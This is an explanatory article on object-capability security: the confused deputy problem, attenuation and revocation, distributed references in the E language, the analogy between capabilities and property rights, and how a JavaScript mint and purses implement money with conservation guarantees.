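# Object capabilities as property rights for software and AI agents

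## What is an object capability?

An object capability is an unforgeable reference that lets a program use one particular object. In programming, an object is a piece of running software that keeps some data together with the operations that work on it, such as a file that other programs can read and write or a counter that they can increase. On most computers, a program opens a file by giving its name to the operating system, which decides whether to allow it. In an object-capability system, the program instead needs a reference to the file, which it cannot make up and must receive from a program that already has one. Any program that holds the reference can use the file without further checks.

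Operating-system researchers worked out the idea in the 1960s. In the 1990s, Mark Miller and the other designers of the programming language E extended it, arguing that references which programs can hold, hand over and withhold are enough like property to support money and contracts that software enforces. Several companies, and later some blockchain projects, tried to build on that argument. It has come up again with AI agents, which take actions through software tools, often on someone's behalf, because an agent usually needs only some of its user's powers.

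### One file, two kinds of permission

Suppose a user named Ann wants to edit one file, a letter, in a text editor. Mainstream systems protect the file with an access control list, which is kept with a resource and records who may do what to it. The entry for the letter reads "Ann: read, write". The editor runs under Ann's account. When she types the file's name, the editor passes it to the operating system, which finds Ann on the list and opens the file. The list has an entry for Ann but none for the editor, so the same check would succeed if the editor tried to open her tax return or every message in her mailbox.

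Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for power a program has because of who runs it, even if nobody granted it that power for the task. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a doctoral thesis on the programming language E, gives the example of Solitaire. The game needs a window to draw in, the player's clicks and one file for the score. On the Windows, Unix and Macintosh systems of the day, it could also delete all the player's files, or search the player's mail and sell what it found.

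With capabilities, Ann picks the letter in a window that belongs to the system, and the system gives the editor a reference to that file. The editor can change the letter but has no way to request the tax return. Unix contains both arrangements, and Miller compares two of its commands for copying a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two names, so the program must already be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, opens both files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` needs no other access to do its job, although Unix still runs it with all the user's authority.

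The aim is least authority, which means giving each program only the powers its task needs. Miller stresses that these powers must still be enough to get the job done. Permissions fixed in advance do badly at this because nobody knows beforehand which file Ann will want to edit next. If choosing a file also gives the program permission to edit it, nobody has to predict her choice.

### The confused deputy

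Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

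Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or declare whether it was using its own licence or its user's. Some applications soon needed more than two hats, and there were licences for things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

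Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler acted for two parties and had no way to specify which one it was acting for. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Capabilities remove the opportunity for this trick. The compiler holds a reference to the statistics file and uses it for statistics. A user who wants debugging output must give the compiler a reference to the output's destination, and a user without access to the billing file has no reference to it to give. Knowing the name "(SYSX)BILL" doesn't help, because the compiler no longer looks up names. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe the same fix in ordinary Unix, where a small launcher with little authority of its own opens the debug file and passes the open file to the compiler.

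Object capabilities prevent only some confused deputy attacks. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. For every memory location the attacker would like to overwrite, either the attacker's input must make no difference to the final value, or the attacker must have been able to write that value directly. Capabilities meet this definition when the attacker has to supply the destination, as at Tymshare, but not when the deputy rightly holds the destination and the attacker supplies the contents, as when a web server copies hostile input into a database. Capabilities would stop every attack only if trusted code never held the sensitive references, and Rajani and colleagues concede that a language with that restriction would have almost no practical use. Joining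 designation to authority therefore controls who may choose the target, but programmers must still control what the deputy writes there. This problem is likely to grow if AI agents multiply confusable deputies, as Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts.

### How an object gets a reference

The literature likes to give objects human names. Let Alice be a text editor, Bob a printer and Carol a document, all of them pieces of software. Miller lists four ways in which Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol:

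- Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: Alice already holds a reference to Carol, and creates Bob with that reference built in.
- Introduction: all three exist, Alice holds references to both of the others, and Alice sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol, such as `bob.print(carol)`.

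The last of these is the most common case. One message tells Bob which document to print and gives Bob the power to read it. To send it, Alice needs references to both Bob and Carol. Without a reference to Bob, Alice cannot pass Bob anything, however freely it can use Carol. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can therefore never become connected, because no object can introduce them. To keep a suspect program away from Carol, it is enough to ensure that no chain of references joins the two.

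In many languages, an object can reach or communicate with another without having been given a reference to it. C++ lets a program turn a number into a pointer, so Bob could guess Carol's memory address. Java has variables that belong to no particular object, and two objects can communicate through them. Van Cutsem (2024), in *Capability-based financial instruments*, sets four conditions for an object-capability language: programs cannot forge references; objects can keep their own references private; code has no powers that its creator cannot withhold, such as the power to import any module; and sharing a reference is the only way to delegate authority. The second condition is encapsulation, which means other code can reach an object's internal state only through the operations the object offers. Without it, Bob could copy references from inside Alice that Alice never shared, which would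 defeat the other conditions.

### Narrowing a right and taking it back

A reference to Carol gives Bob everything Carol offers for as long as he keeps it, which is often too much. Attenuation means deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one before passing it on. In Van Cutsem's example, Alice should only write to a log of messages and Bob should only read from it. The program creates the log with two functions, `write` and `read`, and gives `write` to Alice and `read` to Bob. Neither function gives access to the other, so Bob cannot write to the log, even though no list records this restriction. In plain JavaScript, however, a function is an object that its holder can alter, so Bob could tamper with `read` before another part of the program used it. Hardened JavaScript, a restricted version of the language, therefore has a `harden` operation that a program can use to freeze the functions,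 and whatever a holder can reach through their properties, before handing them out.

Alice can take access back only by preparing for it in advance. Miller uses a pattern that David Redell described in 1974. Alice makes two small objects that share an on/off switch. One, the caretaker, forwards every message to Carol while the switch is on and returns an error when it is off. The other, the gate, sets the switch. Alice keeps the gate and gives Bob the caretaker, which Bob uses as if it were Carol. If Bob passes the caretaker to a fourth object, Ted, then Ted can reach Carol only through it, so Alice can cut off both Bob and Ted with a single message to the gate.

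If Carol ever answers a message with a direct reference to itself, Bob can use that reference to bypass the caretaker. To prevent this, Miller describes a membrane, which wraps each reference that crosses it in either direction in its own caretaker. The same switch controls all of these caretakers. The membrane lets plain data through unwrapped, and nothing can take back data that Bob has already read.

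Miller distinguishes an object's permission, which is what it can do directly with the references it holds, from its authority, which is the effects it can cause, including through other objects. When Alice throws the switch, Bob loses no permission, because it can still send messages to the caretaker, but it loses its authority over Carol. Much of the old dispute about revocation depends on this distinction.

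### References between machines

Within one computer, the language or operating system prevents programs from forging references. That guarantee doesn't cover messages from other people's computers, so E uses cryptography for those. E groups objects into vats, each roughly a process with its own memory. When a vat first sends out a reference to Carol, it generates a large random number to represent her. Miller calls this a Swiss number, after the popular belief that anyone who knows a Swiss bank account's number can access the account.

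Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are on three different machines, and Alice introduces Bob to Carol. Alice's vat sends Bob's vat the fingerprint of a public key that identifies Carol's vat, some hints about its network location, and Carol's Swiss number. Bob's vat follows the hints and checks that the machine that answers holds the matching private key. Bob's vat reveals the Swiss number only after the two machines have set up an encrypted connection. The key check stops another machine from posing as Carol's, and the Swiss number keeps out anyone who hasn't been introduced to Carol. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* gets a similar effect on the web with ordinary HTTPS addresses that end in a random string.

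An unguessable secret is weaker protection than an unforgeable pointer. Miller points out that the operator of one vat could read such a reference over the telephone to the operator of another, which is a convenient way to make a first connection. But anyone who learns the secret, from a stolen email or a carelessly kept file, has the whole right, and Carol's vat cannot tell the thief from Bob. If Alice gave each recipient a separate caretaker, it can switch off the leaked reference without cutting off everyone else, as would happen if they all shared a single reference. An attacker who takes over Bob's machine can misuse every reference that the objects there hold, but gains no others.

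Switching off a gate can also fail. If the network goes down, Alice's message may never reach a gate on Carol's machine, leaving Bob with access. Miller's answer is a dead man's switch, which makes the gate turn itself off if it loses contact with Alice for longer than a set time.

### Turns and promises

Each vat in E keeps a queue of incoming messages and processes them one at a time. A turn is the processing of one message to completion. No other message can affect the vat's objects during a turn, so code can check a balance and then reduce it without a second request changing the balance in between.

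An object can call another object in the same vat directly and wait for the answer. To reach an object in a different vat, it must use an eventual send, which places a message in the other vat's queue and lets the sender carry on. Because vats never wait for one another, no two can get stuck waiting for each other, though Miller grants that a computation can still get stuck in other ways. The sender receives a promise, an object that stands for a result that has not yet arrived. It can attach code to run when the result arrives, and it can send messages to the promise in the meantime. For example, a program in New York can request a document from Tokyo and immediately send a second request, for the document's first page, to the promise for the document. Sending both requests together saves a round trip across the Pacific. If the first request fails, its promise breaks, and so do the promises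 that depend on it.

Turns keep outside messages from interfering, but a direct call to another object can still lead back into the caller before the caller has finished, a hazard known as reentrancy. One habit Van Cutsem found in a set of well-written contracts is dealing with untrusted parties only through eventual sends.

### From operating systems to JavaScript

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn set out the model in the mid-1960s, in a design for the supervisor program of a shared computer. Research and commercial operating systems followed, including Hardy's KeyKOS and its successor, Jonathan Shapiro's EROS. Hardy had feared that capabilities would use too much storage, but he reports that they replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than their list-based equivalents. Hardy was describing his own product, but his account does answer the suspicion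 that capabilities needed too many computing resources.

The same idea also developed in programming languages. In 1973, Carl Hewitt introduced Actors, a model in which programs interact only by messages. Miller describes its rules for acquiring references as essentially the same as his own. The language Joule adopted this approach. Programmers at Electric Communities then extended Java for secure distributed programming, and in 1997 they drew on Joule and this extended Java, now called Original-E, to make E. The company later released E as open source when its business plans changed.

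After E, most of the work went into removing the unsafe parts of languages already in use. Joe-E did this for Java, and Caja and Secure EcmaScript did it for JavaScript. JavaScript suited this approach because its functions can already hide variables from outside code and its programs already run in turns. Hardened JavaScript continues this work, and the company Agoric uses it for contracts that run on a blockchain.

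### The standard objections

For decades, textbooks and papers repeated that capabilities are access control lists in another form, that nobody can stop them from spreading, and that nobody can revoke them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues against all three claims. It is a partisan paper, written by the designers of E and EROS among others, but its arguments are specific enough to check.

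The claim that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent rests on a table that Butler Lampson drew up in 1971, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access control list is a column of the table and a capability list is a row, so the two seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows permissions at one moment but not how they can change. Someone who may edit a file's access list can generally add any user to it, whereas in a capability system one program can give another access only if it can already reach that program. An access list also has to name its users, which in practice requires a stable set of accounts, while every running object in a capability system can hold a different set of permissions.

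Rajani and colleagues later supported the conclusion with a proof. In their model, a program that stores a write reference it has no right to use runs to the end under access control, which blocks only actual writes, but stops at once under capabilities. However, their version of capabilities checks every reference against an explicit policy, which E does not do, so the proof is about a system closely related to, but different from, the ones in dispute.

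The claim that capabilities spread without limit goes back to Earl Boebert in 1984. Boebert imagined one program cleared for ordinary files and another cleared for secrets, where the second may read ordinary files but must not write to them. The first program stores its own capability to write an ordinary file inside that file. The second reads the file, picks up the capability, and uses it to write secrets into the file. This attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can. Miller and colleagues accept Boebert's reasoning but reject that assumption. Most capability systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, treat reading data and receiving a capability as separate operations, and the secret-reading program would have permission only to read data. Shapiro and Samuel Weber formally verified in 2000 that EROS could confine a program.

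Boebert's argument does hold where a capability is just a string of bits, which is how E represents references between machines. Miller writes in the thesis that if two machines can exchange any bits at all, neither capabilities nor anything else can prevent them from exchanging permissions. Confinement works only within a platform that all the parties trust.

The *Myths* paper offers Redell's caretaker as a way to revoke capabilities. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro argue that the supposed proofs that revocation is impossible came from analyses that looked only at how permissions were arranged and ignored what programs such as the caretaker do with them.

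The security field was slow to agree. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, told a mailing list that the Usenix Security conference had rejected the *Myths* paper. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog sympathetic to capabilities, attributed the long resistance partly to academic tribalism and partly to engineers' often healthy wariness of novelty. Jerry Leichter had a more substantial complaint, which Frantz (2015) quotes in a mailing-list reply, *Capability Myths Demolished*. Leichter admired much of the paper but thought it cheated by answering each supposed limitation of capabilities with an extension to the model.

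Leichter's complaint seems unfair in theory, since a caretaker is an ordinary object and needs no change to the rules, but it has some force in practice. Alice must think of the caretaker before handing Carol over, because she can't take back a direct reference later. An administrator with an access control list can remove a name at any time. The administrator can also read the list to see who has access, and Miller concedes that capability systems have a disadvantage here. If a security officer asked a capability system for everyone with permission to use Carol, the list would omit Bob, because Alice had taken the precaution of giving him only a caretaker. Miller's defence is that Unix has the same problem, since any user can run a program that passes on other people's requests.

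## Why did its designers compare it to property?

An access control list lets whoever keeps the list make decisions about a resource, while a capability lets whoever holds the reference make them. Miller, Tom Van Cutsem and Bill Tulloh thought economists and lawyers had already encountered this difference. Their 2013 paper, *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, argues that societies have long had to keep people from spoiling one another's use of shared things. It argues that programmers face the same problem, and that capabilities solve it in much the same way as property.

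### Shared memory as a commons

Economists call this problem the tragedy of the commons. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues summarise Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that the users of a commons cannot escape a process that destroys the resource they depend on. On a pasture open to everyone, each herder gains by adding another animal, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing.

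Miller and colleagues see the same problem in global mutable state, which is data that every part of a program can read and change. Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in such data. After the checkout code reads a price, a buggy discount routine or a hostile script in an advertisement may change it, so programmers cannot safely write code that relies on it. The resemblance to a pasture is loose, because grazing uses up the grass, while the harm here comes from one piece of code interfering with another.

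For the remedies, the paper borrows legal scholar Henry Smith's distinction, from *Exclusion versus Governance* (2002), between two strategies for defining rights over a resource. Under a governance strategy, a village might admit only its own households to the pasture and allow each of them ten cows. Under a property strategy, it would divide the pasture into plots, let each owner decide how to use theirs, and keep only general rules about how people acquire, exchange and protect plots.

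Miller and colleagues class access control lists as governance because the lists regulate what insiders may do, while firewalls and antivirus software keep outsiders away. Capabilities follow the property strategy because each holder decides how to use an object and whether to share it. Miller and colleagues favor capabilities, arguing that governance tends to break down as users and kinds of use multiply. More outsiders need to be let in, and administrators cannot keep the lists up to date with everyone's changing needs.

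### Where the idea came from

The argument owes much to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Boettke and King (2026) read all of Hayek's work as a study of how institutions help people to generate and pass on knowledge, with property rights playing a key part. The facts needed to use resources well, such as which file Ann will want to edit next, are scattered among many people, and a planner cannot collect them all in time. Followers of Hayek hold that a competitive market can solve this "knowledge problem" and a central planner cannot. Tulloh and Miller (2006) start from this claim in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries*.

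Miller and colleagues take from the philosopher Hillel Steiner the idea that rights divide up the possible actions so that people's separate plans do not collide. For example, a landowner can decide what to sow without consulting the neighbours. Programmers need something similar because they combine pieces of software whose writers never met, and *The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order* likens that task to the economists' problem of coordinating plans. The paper also quotes the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who marvelled that nearly every right to use nearly every physical object belongs to an identifiable person or firm, and that the records are kept current as people are born or die and companies dissolve. The comparison goes back at least to a 1988 proposal for markets inside software, which treated encapsulation as a reinvention of property rights,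 according to the summary *Miller & Drexler (1988) Markets and Computation*.

### Property, contract and tort

Miller and colleagues call a plain reference one kind of electronic right, or eright, meaning a right that software represents and enforces. The reference is possessory, like some rights in property law, which means whoever has it can use it at their own discretion and pass it on. They then match the rules of capability systems to three branches of private law, following an account by the legal scholar Richard Epstein.

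Property law determines who first owns a thing, just as object creation determines who holds the first reference to a new object. Contract law governs transfers, and in a capability system messages carry rights from one object to another. Tort law protects owners from interference by letting people sue over trespass and similar wrongs, and encapsulation protects objects from interference.

The comparison is closest for creation. Tort law usually makes the wrongdoer pay after the harm is done, while encapsulation prevents the interference but offers no compensation if a bug lets it through. The comparison is loosest for contract, because most contracts bind people to do something later, while a message that hands Bob a reference to Carol takes effect at once and creates no obligation. Programmers have to write another program to represent an agreement with terms.

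### Smart contracts

Nick Szabo, a programmer and legal scholar, had already named such programs. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1994) defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". He wanted these protocols to handle ordinary terms such as payment dates and liens, reduce fraud and accidents, and make trusted intermediaries less necessary. Card terminals in shops were crude early examples. A more ambitious example was a car bought on credit that would start only for its rightful owner and would return control of the keys to the bank if the owner stopped paying. Szabo saw that this would need exceptions, since it would be "rude" to disable a car doing 75 on the freeway.

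He also saw a danger in what he called "smart fine print", actions the software takes without a party seeing them. Grocery tills of the time did not show customers whether a database was linking their names to their purchases, and the clerks didn't know either.

The 2013 paper describes a smart contract as a program whose behaviour enforces the terms of an arrangement between parties. Miller and colleagues propose smart contracts for deals where legal contracts are impractical because the deals are too small, happen automatically or belong to no particular jurisdiction. They do not propose replacing legal contracts with smart contracts.

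Programmers already used the word "contract" for a check that a piece of code receives and returns what its author specified. When Miller announced the paper on a mailing list about JavaScript's design, Sam Tobin-Hochstadt was surprised that it cited none of the work on these contracts since the 1980s. Miller (2013), in *New paper*, answered that such checks typically find bugs during development, while smart contracts protect people from misbehaviour once the software is in use. Tobin-Hochstadt disagreed, saying that the checks also catch errors and assign responsibility in finished systems. He thought a sufficiently expressive version could state the paper's own trading contract.

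Blockchains have since changed the meaning of "smart contract". A blockchain is a network of independent computers that run the same code and compare their answers. Agoric's encyclopedia entry *Smart Contracts* says that Vitalik Buterin used the term in 2014 for an automated agent on the Ethereum blockchain with its own address and balance, and that people later extended it to any code that runs on a blockchain. The *Internet Policy Review* glossary entry *Smart contracts* now gives roughly that definition, which includes programs that enforce no agreement but excludes a program on a bank's server that does. Szabo's original definition did not mention blockchains, and neither E nor the 2013 design needed one.

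### How references differ from money

Half of most trades is money, so Miller and colleagues compare plain references with money. They find four differences:

- References are shareable and money is exclusive. After Alice sends Bob a reference, both of them can use the object. A seller doesn't count as paid until the buyer can no longer spend the same money.
- References are specific and money is fungible. A reference picks out one particular object, but one dollar is as good as another.
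- References are opaque and money is measurable. A program can use an object without knowing how it will react, whereas a seller must be able to check how much money has arrived.
- References are exercisable and money is symbolic. The holder of a reference can do something with it. Money is useful only in exchange.

Some of these differences don't weaken the comparison with property, because money is an unusual kind of property. A car, like a reference, is a specific thing that its owner can use. The important difference is exclusivity, which cars and dollars have and plain references lack. Someone who sells a car gives it up, and people need partnerships, companies and other legal devices to share things. The paper acknowledges that software has the opposite problem, since sharing is easy and exclusivity is hard. A plain reference is therefore more like a house key that any holder can copy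 than like the house itself.

### Access without limits

Szabo's *Scarce Objects* (2004) had raised a related objection nine years earlier. Access control decides whether someone may use a resource. Once access is granted, Szabo wrote, both basic capabilities and access lists leave the use "effectively unlimited in scope". A program with a reference to a database can query it once or ten million times. Such use can deplete computing resources, as overgrazing depletes a pasture, because processor time, storage and bandwidth are limited.

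Szabo concluded that raw capabilities between machines fail to give least authority, the goal their designers set. No task needs infinite resources, so a reference that grants only what the task needs must be finite in every respect. He proposed limiting the resources each call could use, the number of calls each right allowed, and the number of rights in circulation.

His design uses tickets, each good for one call or a fixed number of calls. An issuer signs the tickets. A provider holds the object and accepts a ticket with each request. A transfer agent adds a ticket's number to a list of cancelled tickets whenever someone uses the ticket or passes it on, so nobody can spend it twice. A ticket might entitle its holder to a searchable database with up to 10 megabytes of storage and a standard response time. Because any such database will do, these tickets are interchangeable and people can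 trade them much like cash.

Szabo described hypothetical software and made some large claims for it, including that it would solve denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a service with requests. His narrower point is correct, but it applies to a bare reference, not to what programmers can build from one. He himself suggested implementing scarce objects on top of E. With ordinary attenuation, a programmer can already put a counter in a small object that forwards a hundred calls to the database and then refuses the rest.

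Exclusive transfer takes another step. In the 2013 mailing-list discussion, Kevin Reid described an operation on a resource that creates a new reference to it and makes the old one useless. Suppose Alice sends Bob a reference to a concert ticket. At first, both can use it. Bob then asks the issuer's software to exchange it, and if the exchange succeeds, he gets a new reference and Alice's stops working. Programs can transfer money in the same way, by emptying one purse, an object that holds units of a currency, into another. Miller and colleagues use the same approach to give a party the right to take one side of a particular contract. This right is exclusive and measurable, like money, but it is also specific and can be exercised, like a plain reference.

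Programmers can add the missing properties, but then Bob can no longer rely on possession alone. He must reach the issuer and trust its records. Szabo's list of cancelled tickets is also a central record, although it lists tickets rather than people. Reid also admitted that real examples were hard to find. Hardly anyone was writing capability code for parties who distrusted each other in such detail, and programmers generally preferred designs in which everyone had a separate copy and nobody needed exclusive access.

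### Does governance break down?

The 2013 paper argues for its claim about governance but presents no measurements. It does acknowledge the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose book *Governing the Commons* (1990) described communities that successfully managed shared resources without dividing them up.

Some of Ostrom's later work fits the claim. *The struggle to govern the commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) reports that stable communities protected from outside forces have sustained resources for centuries, but that their arrangements often fail when change is rapid. Ostrom (2008) adds that governance has been harder to establish globally than locally. A scoping review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, supports Ostrom's principles for running a commons and finds that members must know one another and be able to communicate. Programs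 that interact on an open network often don't meet those conditions.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, studied 5,216 amateur servers for the video game Minecraft. Each server's administrator could install plug-ins that enforced rules, for example by banning vandals or saving memory. They measured success by the number of players who returned at least once a week for a month. Servers built for more players had more rules, and the association between extra rules and success was stronger on larger servers. Larger servers also gave administrators more power, though this did not predict success. Plug-ins for exchange between players were not significantly linked to size or success.

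This is a case of software communities adding governance as they grew, but the evidence is only a correlation. The largest server admitted 284 players at once, far fewer than the users of a big company's network. Administrators also made all the decisions, so the study did not compare governance with a system in which players held rights of their own. Ostrom's evidence has a similar gap when applied to access lists. One of her principles is that the people who use a resource help make its rules, but the users of a company's computers seldom write its access policy.

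Yoder, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise of Collective Action for Large-Scale Commons Dilemmas*, think that governance can be extended to bigger problems. They treat Ostrom's principles as one way to make people notice a problem, take part and keep to the rules. Other institutions might do the same at a larger scale. This is a proposal, but it suggests that when one form of governance fails, others may still work. Ostrom (2008) likewise blamed part of the poor record on officials and analysts who recommended a single ideal solution for every resource.

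Smith's work supports the paper less than its use of his terms implies. He treats exclusion and governance as ends of a spectrum within property rights, and his 2002 theory allows for governance to increase as well as exclusion. Smith (2007), in *Intellectual Property as Property*, does endorse the comparison with software, because a right to exclude hides the owner's affairs behind a boundary, much as a module hides its workings from the rest of a program. But the law adds governance where particular conflicts have high stakes. Trespass law keeps strangers off land whatever the owner does there, and zoning then restricts a few uses, such as running a factory beside houses. Smith considers how much of each to use an empirical question. Applied to software, his account favours giving out references by default and adding rules about use where misuse would do serious harm, as Szabo's tickets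 do for scarce computing resources.

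## How can programs build money from capabilities?

Handing over a plain reference can't count as payment, because the payer still has it afterwards. In 2000, Mark Miller, Chip Morningstar and Bill Frantz described a solution in *Capability-based Financial Instruments*. An object called a mint creates the units of a currency, and purses hold them. Anyone with a reference to a purse can spend the money in it, but the same money can't be in two purses at once, because a transfer raises one purse's balance only by lowering another's.

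### The mint in 20 lines

Miller and colleagues rewrote the mint in 2013 in 20 lines of JavaScript. The code runs on a machine that belongs to the issuer, the party whose software creates the units and records who holds them. The issuer calls `makeMint` once for each currency. The call sets up an empty private table and returns a function, `mint`, which makes purses. Calling `mint(100)` makes a purse holding 100 new units.

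Every purse offers three operations:

- `getBalance` returns the number of units in the purse.
- `makePurse` creates an empty purse for the same currency.
- `deposit(amount, source)` moves units into this purse from another one.

A purse has no operation that callers can use to take money out. `mint` stores the function that lowers each purse's balance, `decr`, next to that purse in the private table. The code for `deposit` can look up entries in the table, but no code outside the mint has a reference to the table.

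A deposit must change the balances of two purses, but encapsulation lets each purse reach only its own. Noble, Drossopoulou and colleagues, in *Abstract Data Types in Object-Capability Systems*, treat this as the main difficulty in building a mint. If purses let any caller write to their balances, `deposit` would be simple, but anyone with a reference to a purse could set its balance to any number. The private table solves this by letting purses of one currency adjust each other's balances while denying access to everyone else.

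### One payment

Suppose Alice and Bob have accounts at the same issuer. Alice's main purse holds 100 dollars and Bob's holds 50. Alice wants to buy something from Bob for 10 dollars. If she sent him a reference to her main purse, he could take all 100, so she makes a new purse for this payment.

| Step | Alice's main purse | Payment purse | Bob's main purse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | none | 50 | 150 |
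| Alice makes the payment purse | 100 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Alice deposits 10 into it | 90 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Alice sends Bob a reference to it | 90 | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Bob deposits the 10 into his main purse | 90 | 0 | 60 | 150 |

Sending the reference doesn't change any balance. Both Alice and Bob can then spend the 10 dollars, and Alice could still move them back to her main purse. Bob therefore calls `deposit(10, payment)` on his own main purse and holds the goods until the issuer's machine confirms that the deposit succeeded. The two deposits run in separate turns, so only the first to arrive succeeds. If Alice's arrives first, Bob's fails and the balances are 100, 0 and 50.

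### Inside a deposit

When Bob's request reaches the issuer, `deposit` works through these steps:

1. It waits until the source, which may be a promise, has resolved to an actual object. Everything after this happens in a single turn.
2. It adds 10 to Bob's 50 and checks that 60 is a whole number, is not negative and is small enough for JavaScript to represent exactly. It does not store the 60 yet.
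3. It looks up the source in the private table to find the matching `decr`. If the table has no entry for the source, the deposit fails.
4. It checks that the amount, 10, is also a non-negative whole number. A negative amount would send the money the wrong way.
5. It calls `decr`, which subtracts 10 from the payment purse's 10, checks that the result is not negative, and stores the new balance of 0.
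6. It adds 10 to Bob's balance, which becomes 60.

The code runs every check before it changes either balance. Miller and colleagues call the moment between the two, just before `decr` stores the new balance, the commit point. The order matters because an error stops the code where it occurs. If the code raised Bob's balance first and the payment purse then turned out to be empty, it would have created 10 dollars from nothing. If it lowered the payment purse's balance first and Bob's new balance then failed the check for being too large, 10 dollars would disappear.

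### Spotting a counterfeit

Alice might send Bob an object that she wrote herself. Its `getBalance` could return 10, or a million, and its `deposit` could report success every time. Bob cannot expose the fake by calling its methods. *Swapsies on the Internet* (Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller, 2015) considers giving every object a method that reports whether the object is trustworthy, and rejects the idea because an untrustworthy object would return "true".

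Bob relies on his own main purse instead. He got his reference to it from the issuer when he opened his account, so Alice had no chance to tamper with it. When he makes the deposit, the code checks whether Alice's object is in the private table. The lookup uses only the object's identity and runs none of Alice's code. An object that `mint` did not make has no entry, however well it imitates a purse. The same check rejects a real purse from a different currency, because every call to `makeMint` creates a separate table. The separate tables also let an issuer use the same 20 lines for company shares.

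The version in E, from 2000, used sealed boxes for the same purpose. *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) reprints the code. For each currency, the mint creates a sealer, which puts an object into an opaque box, and an unsealer, the only thing that can open boxes from that sealer. Noble and colleagues compare the pair to the public and private keys used in encryption. Any caller can request a purse's `decr` function, but the purse returns it in a sealed box. During a deposit, Bob's purse gets this box from the source purse and tries to open it.

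A counterfeit purse has no access to the sealer, so it cannot make a box that will open. It could pass on a box from a real purse, but the deposit would then take real money from that purse, so Bob would still be paid. One disadvantage of the E version is that it has to call the source to get the box, so code that Alice may have written runs in the middle of the deposit. The call comes before either balance changes, so Alice's code cannot run while the transfer is half finished.

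### Conservation and its limits

Someone who has only purses cannot change the total supply of a currency. Reading a balance changes nothing, a purse made with `makePurse` starts at zero, and `deposit` subtracts an amount from one purse and adds the same amount to another. New money comes only from `mint`, which the issuer keeps to itself. Drossopoulou and Noble list six properties from the 2000 paper, including that only someone with the mint can violate conservation of its currency and that the mint can inflate only its own currency.

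They go through the operations of a Java version one at a time to argue that it conserves the money supply, and they point out an unstated assumption that nobody destroys a purse. Computers routinely reclaim the memory of objects that no program can reach. If one of those objects is a purse holding 10 dollars, the money supply falls by 10 dollars, much as it does when a banknote burns.

A small change to the code can also break conservation. In the Java version, every purse contains a hidden reference to its mint. Drossopoulou and Noble note that adding a `getMint` method, which would look harmless to most programmers, would let anyone with a purse print money.

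### What each party has to trust

Conservation protects users from each other but not from the issuer. Alice and Bob must trust the issuer with their money, though with nothing else, while the issuer does not need to trust them. The issuer can make everyone's money worth less by calling `mint` as often as it likes, ignore Bob's requests, or shut down the machine. It can also replace the 20 lines with different code, since Bob sees only the program's replies.

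Alice has to trust Bob as well, because she pays before he delivers. An escrow exchange can remove that risk. She must also keep the references to her purses secret, since a thief who copies a reference can spend the money in that purse.

Everyone depends on the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Here that includes the issuer's computer, its version of JavaScript, the encryption on its network connections, and whatever preserves the balances if the computer crashes. Suppose the computer confirms Bob's deposit, crashes before saving the new balances, and restarts with the 10 dollars back in the payment purse. Bob has already handed over the goods, but Alice can spend the money again.

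Miller and colleagues planned to prevent this with NodeKen, a system that would save the program's state at the end of every turn, before sending any replies. NodeKen did not exist when they published the paper. The code fits in 20 lines partly because it leaves this work to the platform.

### Specifying a purse among strangers

An ordinary specification describes what an operation does when used correctly. For example, it might state that `deposit` moves the requested amount if both purses belong to the same mint and the source has enough money. In *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs*, Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2020) explain that this is not enough for a bank, which could meet the specification of every listed operation and still have an extra one, `steal`, that empties all the accounts into a thief's. Banning extra operations would be too strict, because it would also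 rule out harmless ones, such as one that counts deposits.

Their solution is to specify what must be true before a balance can change. They give three conditions for a simple bank. A balance changes only if someone calls `deposit` with that account as the source or the destination. It changes only if some object outside the bank has a reference to the account. The bank never gives a reference to an existing account to an object that doesn't already have one. A bank with a deposit counter can satisfy all three, but one with `steal` cannot. The paper provides a formal language for writing such conditions, but does not prove that a particular bank meets them.

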